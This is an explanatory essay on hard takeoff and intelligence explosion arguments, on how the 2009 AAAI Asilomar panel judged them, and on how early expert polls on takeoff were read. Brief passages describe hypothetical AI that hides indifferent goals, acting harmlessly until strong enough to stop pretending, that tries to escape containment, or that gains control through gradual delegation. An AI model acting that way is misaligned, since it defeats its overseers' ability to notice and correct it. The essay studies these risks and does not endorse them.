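# What AI researchers have thought about a hard takeoff, and why the field adopted safety and security measures slowly

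## What a hard takeoff is, and which precautions are at issue

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for institutions to respond. In most accounts, the mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. If each round makes the next one faster or larger, the result is an intelligence explosion. Both the idea and the advice to think about control beforehand date from the early 1960s, but for decades few academics took up the idea. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers observed that most of the discussion had happened on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off.

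### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could presumably do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

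Good wanted the machine built, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. The paper briefly mentions that the human race might become redundant. Good expected the step from human level to ultraintelligence to be short. He guessed that if a machine could be built to match a person at all, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. In an earlier essay (Good, 1962), he had proposed a form of control in which there would eventually be only one such machine, run by the United Nations.

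Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises to find where it might fail. In his version, there will be human-level AI, soon followed by AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that by AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The argument depends most on the last step, which rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. That thesis could be false. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5, and so on, the machines will keep improving forever but level off about 21 per cent above where they started.

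### Three claims that people run together

People who argue about Good's paper often treat three claims as one: that AI can improve AI, that this process speeds up, and that the resulting AI is hard to control. Someone could accept the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third.

Hardly anyone now disputes that AI can improve AI. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic put the share of its research and development led by AI at about 26 per cent, though critics quoted there in general terms saw the automation of coding rather than a sign of doom. But a feedback loop can have very little effect. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of recursive improvement too small for anyone to notice. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent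 faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05 per cent of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on which of two opposing effects is larger. Better AI can find more improvements, but improvements get harder to find as the easiest ones are used up. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) expected the first effect to be larger, and progress to be fast enough that superintelligence might arrive before anyone had developed adequate safety measures. AI researchers still disagree about which effect is larger.

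Control is a separate question, because either a fast or a slow loop could in principle produce a machine that does what people ask, or one that does not. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that a powerful but indifferent system might use up resources that people need to live, and might act harmlessly until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Speed makes this worse mainly by shortening the time anyone has to notice and correct it. Speed might also help, since AI systems that do research quickly could work on safety too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step from a technical failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, so excellent performance on a cognitive task is not evidence for the whole chain. That seems right, and it applies to all three claims here.

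### Hard and gradual takeoff

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he classed a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A hard takeoff, which lasts "days to months," overlaps the moderate and fast classes. Anything that takes years or more is gradual.

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition means growth of about 19 per cent a year. AI Impacts searched the historical record for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found candidates only before 3000 BC. A takeoff without the slower doubling first would break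 a pattern of about five thousand years, although that record is weak evidence about AI because AI played no part in it.

The two definitions can also classify the same takeoff differently. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short forum essay, describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily for years but contributes almost nothing to the economy until it is good enough to take over most of it, so a takeoff that looked gradual to engineers would look sudden to economists.

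A gradual takeoff can still be dangerous. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The blog essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. A major law takes about three or four years to pass and come into force. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same problem for institutions in general, which would have to make decisions far faster than they were designed to.

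People can also lose control of AI without a sudden event or a fast loop. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions that hand one consequential decision after another to AI until people can no longer realistically take them back. Delegation alone doesn't amount to losing control, since people may keep the right and the means to reverse it.

### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over AI research, the capability of the best system doubles in the next 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so any number of them fits into less than 24 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, they take 12 months, 14.4, 17.3 and so on. Capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls.

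| Doublings completed | Capability compared with the start | Months elapsed if each takes half as long | Months elapsed if each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 18 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 21 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 32 times | 23.25 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 23.98 | 311.5 |

If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes *q* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take *T*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − *q*). For *q* below 1, this total approaches *T*/(1 − *q*) as *n* grows; when *q* is exactly 1, growth is ordinary exponential. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would stop the series well before infinity. A greater worry is that the gains come so late. Someone watching the halving series at month 18 would have seen only two doublings, which is fast but hardly explosive, yet the thousandfold mark would be less than six months away.

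Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to explain what sets *q*. In the model, the number of computers stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs the same amount of work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in half the time. The halving series therefore assumes no diminishing returns, which is generous. If each doubling needs 2.4 times the work of the last, the doubled workforce takes 1.2 times as long. The tipping point between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling that needs exactly twice the work of the last.

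### What decides which case holds

Economists summarise this balance as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research effort put into it doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. Under Forethought's rule, each doubling would take 89 per cent as long as the last if *r* were 1.2, and 72 per cent as long if it were 1.9. If the first doubling took 12 months, the whole series of doublings would take about nine years in the first case and about three and a half in the second.

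The starting pace matters as much as the ratio. Forethought guesses that full automation might shorten the first doubling to a month or two. If it takes one month, one of the same two series ends after about nine months and the other in under four, which is a hard takeoff or close to it. Even a loop that fades could be alarming at first. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but capability rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

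The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are uncertain. They come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which says that empirical work on the question has relied on flawed data and models. An *r* measured on human researchers also may not stay the same once machines do the research.

A shortage of computing power could stop the loop even if *r* is high. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and a million new AI researchers sharing the existing computers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so the loop could run without more computers. In the second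 model, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest systems, they are strong complements, so extra labour achieves little unless computing power grows in proportion. Nobody has settled which model is closer to the truth.

Training time could also slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run for a leading model can take three months or more. In the halving series, the fourth doubling would have to fit into six weeks. Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model without retraining it, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either would help.

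The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the acceleration on broader grounds. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his case, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and computers plainly did not become 33 million times more intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go and protein folding, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to infer capability from hardware growth. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement through better software, and it also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that whenever the explosion argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on some rescaled version of it.

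### Four kinds of precaution

People who take these possibilities seriously have proposed precautions of four kinds.

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend, not merely what they specify. The idea goes back to Good's word "docile". Yudkowsky and colleagues made it their main approach in 2010 under the name "Friendly AI", by which they meant a system with benevolent motives that stay stable while it rewrites itself.

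Care before publication or release includes testing a result or system, asking who might misuse it, holding back details and releasing it in stages. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider outside evaluation even of systems that a company uses only internally, because automated AI research begins with internal use.

Security protects a system against people who would attack, misuse or steal it. A thief would want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. One security measure is to keep the most capable systems on isolated networks, which would also help contain a system that tried to escape.

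Slowing AI development could mean anything from a pause by one company to an international treaty. A government could, for instance, limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because anyone who ignored it could expect great benefits and a competitive edge from AI.

These precautions burden different people. A researcher who withholds a result gives up credit, engineers give up money and convenience for security, and a company that pauses may lose its lead. The case for some precautions also depends much more on beliefs about takeoff than the case for others. A general slowdown is hard to justify to someone who expects decades of steady progress, but a stolen or sabotaged system does damage whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes, so disbelief in a hard takeoff is a poor reason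 for weak security. In a hard takeoff, the precautions would have to be in place before the first clear warning, because there would be no time to build them afterwards.

### How anyone knows what researchers think

Evidence about researchers' opinions comes from panels, surveys, interviews and open letters, which differ in whose views they include. Organisers choose who sits on a panel. Interviews bring out people's reasons, but usually cover a few dozen people at most. An open letter shows who agreed to sign, but not who read it and declined. A survey comes closest to a fair sample, but most recipients may ignore it, which creates a risk of non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers worry about a hard takeoff. If 30 per cent of the worried researchers answer and only 15 per cent of the others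 do, 90 of the 195 replies come from worried researchers, and the published figure is 46 per cent instead of 30. A low response rate does not prove such a bias. If both groups had answered at 15 per cent, the figure would have been correct. Framing, the way a question is worded, can affect results just as much. Asking for the year by which a machine has an even chance of existing can produce a different forecast from asking for its probability by a fixed year. A researcher who gives a "fast takeoff" almost no chance on Bostrom's definition, minutes to days, might call it quite likely if the question allowed two years.

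## The 2009 panel of AI scientists at Asilomar

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI, including the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Its members were prominent AI researchers who, on the whole, thought an explosion unlikely. Their interim report records what established researchers believed a few years before neural networks began to work well.

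### Who sat on the panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. The panel also included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; Barbara Grosz of Harvard; Andrew Ng, who later built AI systems at Google and Baidu; and Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's driverless car.

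Horvitz gave his reasons in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Technologists and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal, and he felt that computer scientists would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

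AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears about losing control of computers, to sort the "myths and potential realities" in those fears, and to consider whether research guidelines or limits on the behaviour of autonomous systems would be useful. In its instructions, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who predicted that smarter-than-human machines would end the human era.

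The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the subgroup on the pace and control of AI. Milind Tambe's covered disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and phone calls, the members met in private at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI (the New York Times gave 25 February). AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members. In July the chairs and six other members gave a one-hour public briefing at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

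### What the panel concluded

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report that Horvitz and Selman published in August 2009, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It gave no probabilities or dates. McAllester's subgroup suggested that AI scientists tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer-term problems that people could act on.

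The panel still wanted some research on control. Members thought it would be valuable to have better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex computer system might do, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms that accelerating machine intelligence might take. They thought such technical work would help people judge how likely and how dangerous these events were.

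These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If the concept was still too vague for anyone to assess properly, it was early to tell the public that the outcome was unlikely. The panel could have replied that it is often reasonable to dismiss vague predictions, and that whoever makes a prediction should have to make it precise. But that would justify saying only that nobody had shown the outcome to be likely, a weaker message than the subgroup proposed.

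The panel was much more worried about misuse. Tambe's subgroup discussed the possible malicious use of AI by criminals, organisations or hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such efforts yet, but could easily imagine viruses and worms that learned about their victims over a long period and then secretly acted against them. They called for work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The New York Times reported that members also asked what a criminal could do with a speech system that passed for human, and that Horvitz suggested some research might belong in a high-security laboratory.

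So the panel accepted that a threat nobody had yet seen could justify precautions. It may have taken smarter malware more seriously than a machine that could redesign itself because malicious software already existed in 2009 and a smarter version was easy to imagine, whereas the self-redesigning machine had no such predecessor.

Other recommendations concerned privacy, systems that could explain their reasoning, and smoother transfers of control between people and machines. Waltz's subgroup considered who would be liable if an autonomous system caused unexpected and costly damage, and what might happen if machines displayed emotions they did not have.

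### The comparison with 1975

The panel's chairs chose Asilomar partly because it was a pleasant place to think, and partly because biologists had met there in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues became worried in the spring of 1974 that bacteria might pick up genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer. They published an open letter asking for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. The biologists' meeting at Asilomar recommended extending the moratorium for a time and proposed a way of matching each type of experiment to suitable containment. In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines for federally funded research that drew heavily on those recommendations.

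Horvitz and Selman wanted their report to be as crisp and readable as the one the biologists wrote in 1975, but they thought the two meetings had little in common beyond a concern with social responsibility. In 1975 biologists had just learned to modify genetic material, the field was moving fast, and a moratorium was in place. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. Some panel members thought the urgency about AI came from non-experts.

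The two groups did differ in urgency, but the biologists were also acting on hypothetical harms. David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that simple scenarios on paper frightened the group enough that it wanted certain experiments left undone. The biologists could also expect someone to act on their advice, because the National Academy of Sciences had asked them for recommendations to the agency that funded much of the research. The AI panel answered to the president of a scholarly society, and no funder or regulator was waiting for its conclusions.

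In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides looking back on the panel, Selman drew the contrast differently. He noted that the DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and that physical containment dealt with much of that risk. AI has no obvious equivalent to containment. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that driverless cars need. This difference would remain even if progress in AI became very fast.

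The scientists' self-policing in 1975 was a small part of a larger process, as Aidinoff and Kaiser point out, so the usual story also gives them too much credit. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a local review board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and asked for regular laboratory inspections, which the federal guidelines did not require. Berg told the New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. The AI panel also wanted to talk to the public, but mainly to reassure it.

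### The case for the panel's calm

Much of what the panel knew in 2009 supported its scepticism. An intelligence explosion has to start with a machine that can do AI research, and no system came close. Selman recalled that after more than fifty years of work, robots still could not really see or hear. He said that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". AI researchers had also long been too optimistic, and anyone who had doubted every promise of human-level machines since the 1950s would have had an excellent record.

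There was also a good argument for giving priority to nearer-term problems. Privacy, malicious software and badly designed handovers between pilots and autopilots involved systems that people were already using or could soon build. Researchers could work on these problems and test whether the work had helped, which nobody in 2009 could do with a superintelligent machine.

Two panel members, Dietterich and Horvitz, later added a more technical argument in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra item in a problem doubled the work, huge gains in speed would bring only small gains in ability, because a machine a thousand times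 faster than its predecessor could handle only about ten more items in the same time.

This is a serious reason to expect diminishing returns, but not a conclusive one. Such limits usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and practical programs often get by with approximate answers to ordinary ones. The limits also apply to human brains, and the argument doesn't show that the maximum is close to human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally in any depth, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if the risk was very small and far off.

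### The criticisms

The interim report contains almost no argument for its main conclusion. Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to share the rationale for their comfort, but did not say what it was. The nearest thing to a reason is the remark about disappointing progress in the passage on 1975. Slow progress is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2100 and still expect it to lead to a hard takeoff within months.

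A second problem is who took part. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about machine morality, that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. Horvitz and Selman seem to have recognized the gap too, since they recommended including ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in future. They also introduced long-term outcomes as concerns "expressed by lay people" and popular in science fiction. In his slides, Selman likewise attributed the warnings to people outside AI and reported that the panel found them too alarmist.

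Yet McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, shared some of the outsiders' expectations. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to him that July and wrote in a blog post that McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", his name for recursive self-improvement. McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Fortnow disagreed, because he believed that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes McAllester elsewhere calling self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

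A panel with "overall" scepticism could still include a few firm dissenters such as McAllester. But readers of the interim report would not have guessed that a dissenter led the discussion of the subject, and he did not speak at the July briefing. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the panel's findings as more divided. She listed differences of opinion among AI researchers about disruption and loss of control, and the possibility that a technical surprise such as deep learning would produce a jump in capabilities. The interim report mentions neither, and hindsight may have influenced her summary.

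*Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report in 2012 with two short responses. In one, the AI researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's scepticism to disappointment. Without a breakthrough, he wrote, people fall back on a narrow idea of what AI is. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, probably inspired by neuroscience, and cited "deep machine learning" as something neuroscience had already inspired. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have before they could no longer control its development. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might be a historic mistake.

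Vinge was milder than Arel, although he had done more than almost anyone to popularise the singularity. He agreed with the panel that AI research was only one part of a much larger human effort and that better tools for collaboration were valuable. He considered such tools, together with continuing discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. He thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more people would join in over time, mostly for happy reasons.

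### The missing final report

The New York Times expected a report from the meeting by the end of 2009. The 2012 reprint still describes the final report as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the panel now offers only the chairs' interim report and the slides from the July briefing. *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) refers readers to that page and to no other document from the panel. No final report seems to have appeared, though it is hard to be certain from public records alone. If none did, the panel never explained the reasoning that its interim report omitted.

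Horvitz explained in *Reflections and Framing* (2014) that the panel had raised too many questions for a single study, so he put his effort into a successor. He proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, with a new panel of experts every five years. The topics included loss of control and what research might reduce the danger of an intelligence explosion. But Horvitz also worried that premature fear might slow or stop useful research, and he thought that delays in using AI in areas such as healthcare would probably continue to do more harm than the applications people feared. Anyone who weighs the risks this way will want precautions that cause little delay.

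### How opinion had shifted five years later

In his slides, Selman described the mood in 2009 as supportive of careful study but without "high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that about five years later, a "good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Once computers could recognise what was in an image or a recording, the older methods could use the results as input. He expected the combination of perception, learning and planning to be a "game changer".

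He also pointed to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than researchers had then. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted the advance. Large collections of human-labelled data also helped, along with engineering teams and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. This account weakens the panel's best evidence, fifty years of slow progress, because the panel could infer little from it about what an old method would do with a thousand times more computing power.

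Selman thought that some obstacles remained. He gave the example of a sentence in which a large ball crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" is the table, but machines of the time could not reliably work that out.

Other evidence fits his account. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) recalls an "intense but cordial" session on what would happen if AI succeeded, where the speakers included Thrun and a recent AAAI president. Selman himself helped write a 2015 open letter about the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Ju (2015). By 2024 three former panel members, Horvitz, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, had signed *Now, Later, and Lasting*, which suggested that the next several decades "may well be a turning point for humanity".

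But the change was uneven, and Selman's "good fraction" was an impression, not based on a count. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz still saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, and journalists were still quoting Ng as a sceptic. Selman said that even researchers who now expected human-level AI had "no consensus on what should be done". He preferred building safeguards into AI systems to banning research, and suggested mathematically provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor them as they ran.

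## The first expert polls, 2012 to 2016

The 2009 panel gave no probabilities, so nobody could tell how many AI researchers shared its doubts about an intelligence explosion, or how strong those doubts were. The philosopher Vincent Müller and his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom tried to find out with an online questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Within a few years, people on both sides of the AI risk debate were quoting the results, and some misread the percentages.

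*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a few earlier polls. In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 50 of 123 voters thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought it would take more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample.

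### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

They invited about 550 people from four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- **AGI:** people at two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities instead of one specialised skill. Most did technical work, and they were committed to general intelligence as a goal.
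- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and most worked on technical problems.

Müller and Bostrom emailed each person a personal link and up to two reminders, except the Greek researchers, whom they could reach only through a mailing list. The response rate was 65 per cent in the AGI group, 29 per cent among the most-cited authors and 10 per cent among the Greek researchers.

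About two-thirds of the 170 answers to Müller and Bostrom's poll came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, and that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. When Walsh put the question about dates to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, their median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061, two decades later than in the earlier poll. The earlier poll's answers were closer to those of the non-experts Walsh also surveyed. Its figures for the most-cited authors are therefore a better guide to mainstream opinion than its pooled figures, although they come from only 29 people.

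Some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the published dates would be too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to answer, but only three did. The two most-cited authors among those three expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, which is mildly reassuring but far too little evidence to settle the matter.

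### The takeoff question and its results

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "human-level intelligence", which might have put some researchers off or linked the poll to one camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

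For the takeoff question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then gave the probability of "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The answers differed widely between groups. The figures below are medians, except in the last column, which shows averages.

| Group | Answers | Even chance of HLMI by | Far superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | Far superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI | Probability of existential catastrophe |
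|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fairly describes the AGI group's view, but among the most-cited authors, the median estimate of the probability was only 50%.

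The two-year figure is also only a rough measure of belief in a hard takeoff. Two years is longer than "days to months", so a respondent's probability for a hard takeoff should be no higher than their two-year figure. But Müller and Bostrom did not define "greatly surpasses", so a respondent might have counted a machine that does what people do several times faster, which could come from buying more computers without any recursive self-improvement. Respondents also had to estimate what would happen, so someone who thought a hard takeoff was possible but expected developers to be careful might have given a low number.

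They probably also imagined a different kind of machine from the one companies later built. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48 per cent of respondents chose cognitive science, 40 per cent chose neural networks, and about a third chose methods that were still unknown. This uncertainty about how HLMI would work makes their opinions about how fast it would improve less reliable.

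### What a median of 10 per cent means

The 10 per cent in the two-year result is the median probability that respondents gave to a fast takeoff, so about half of them gave 10 per cent or less and about half gave 10 per cent or more. It does not mean that one expert in ten expected a fast takeoff. If five researchers answered 0, 5, 10, 30 and 90 per cent, the median would be 10 and one of the five would think a fast takeoff likely. If all five answered 10, the median would be the same, but none of them would think it likely.

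Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers online, so readers can check how many respondents expected a fast takeoff. By one reader's count, 15 of the 163 people who gave a figure put the two-year probability above 50 per cent. That is about 9 per cent, which is close to the median answer only by coincidence. The average answer was 19 per cent, well above the median, because some respondents gave much higher figures than the rest.

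Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the same mistake with the 30-year result. He reported in 2015 that "75% believe" superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI, but the 75 per cent was the probability that the median respondent gave.

Treating a low probability as a "no" is a mistake. A researcher who gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance doesn't expect one, but may still want someone to prepare for it, just as homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely.

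Müller and Bostrom also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. On average, they gave the two bad outcomes a combined 31 per cent, which became the poll's most alarming headline. The most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes 21 per cent and the two good ones 60 per cent.

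### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In his 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, he complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew on groups such as the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association without giving response rates or the wording of the questions. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both, but his objection to the sample was reasonable.

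Etzioni polled fellows of AAAI, the society that had set up the 2009 panel, which chooses its fellows for sustained contributions to the field. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on his behalf, and 80 replied, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when it would be achieved. None of the respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

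Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline went much further. Other outlets also treated the result as a verdict on Bostrom. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that AI experts were sceptical of his predictions.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Etzioni had asked nobody about a threat to humanity. Müller and Bostrom had. With the two questions side by side, the difference is plain:

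| | Müller and Bostrom on impact | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" | "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" |
| What respondents had to assume | HLMI will exist at some point | Nothing |
| Possible answers | A probability for each of five outcomes | One of three periods, or never |
| Result among leading researchers | On average, 60% for good outcomes, 19% for neutral, 21% for bad | 0%, 7.5%, 67.5% and 25% |

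Two researchers who both expected superintelligence in 2060 would have given the same answer in Etzioni's poll, even if one thought it would probably destroy humanity and the other thought it would be harmless. Their answers are evidence of safety only if a threat more than 25 years away is no threat, and Etzioni did not ask the fellows whether they believed that. Russell did not. He had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's 92.5 per cent included one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger. Bostrom would have chosen the same answer, because he thought the dates in his own poll were, if anything, too early. Only the 25 per cent who answered "never" had ruled out a danger from superintelligence, and even they might have worried about weaker systems.

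Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two polls agree. More than half of the most-cited authors thought it would take over 25 years for HLMI to become even 50 per cent likely, so most of Etzioni's fellows could be expected to put superintelligence at least that far off. They compared the risk to climate change, which few people would ignore just because its worst effects are decades away.

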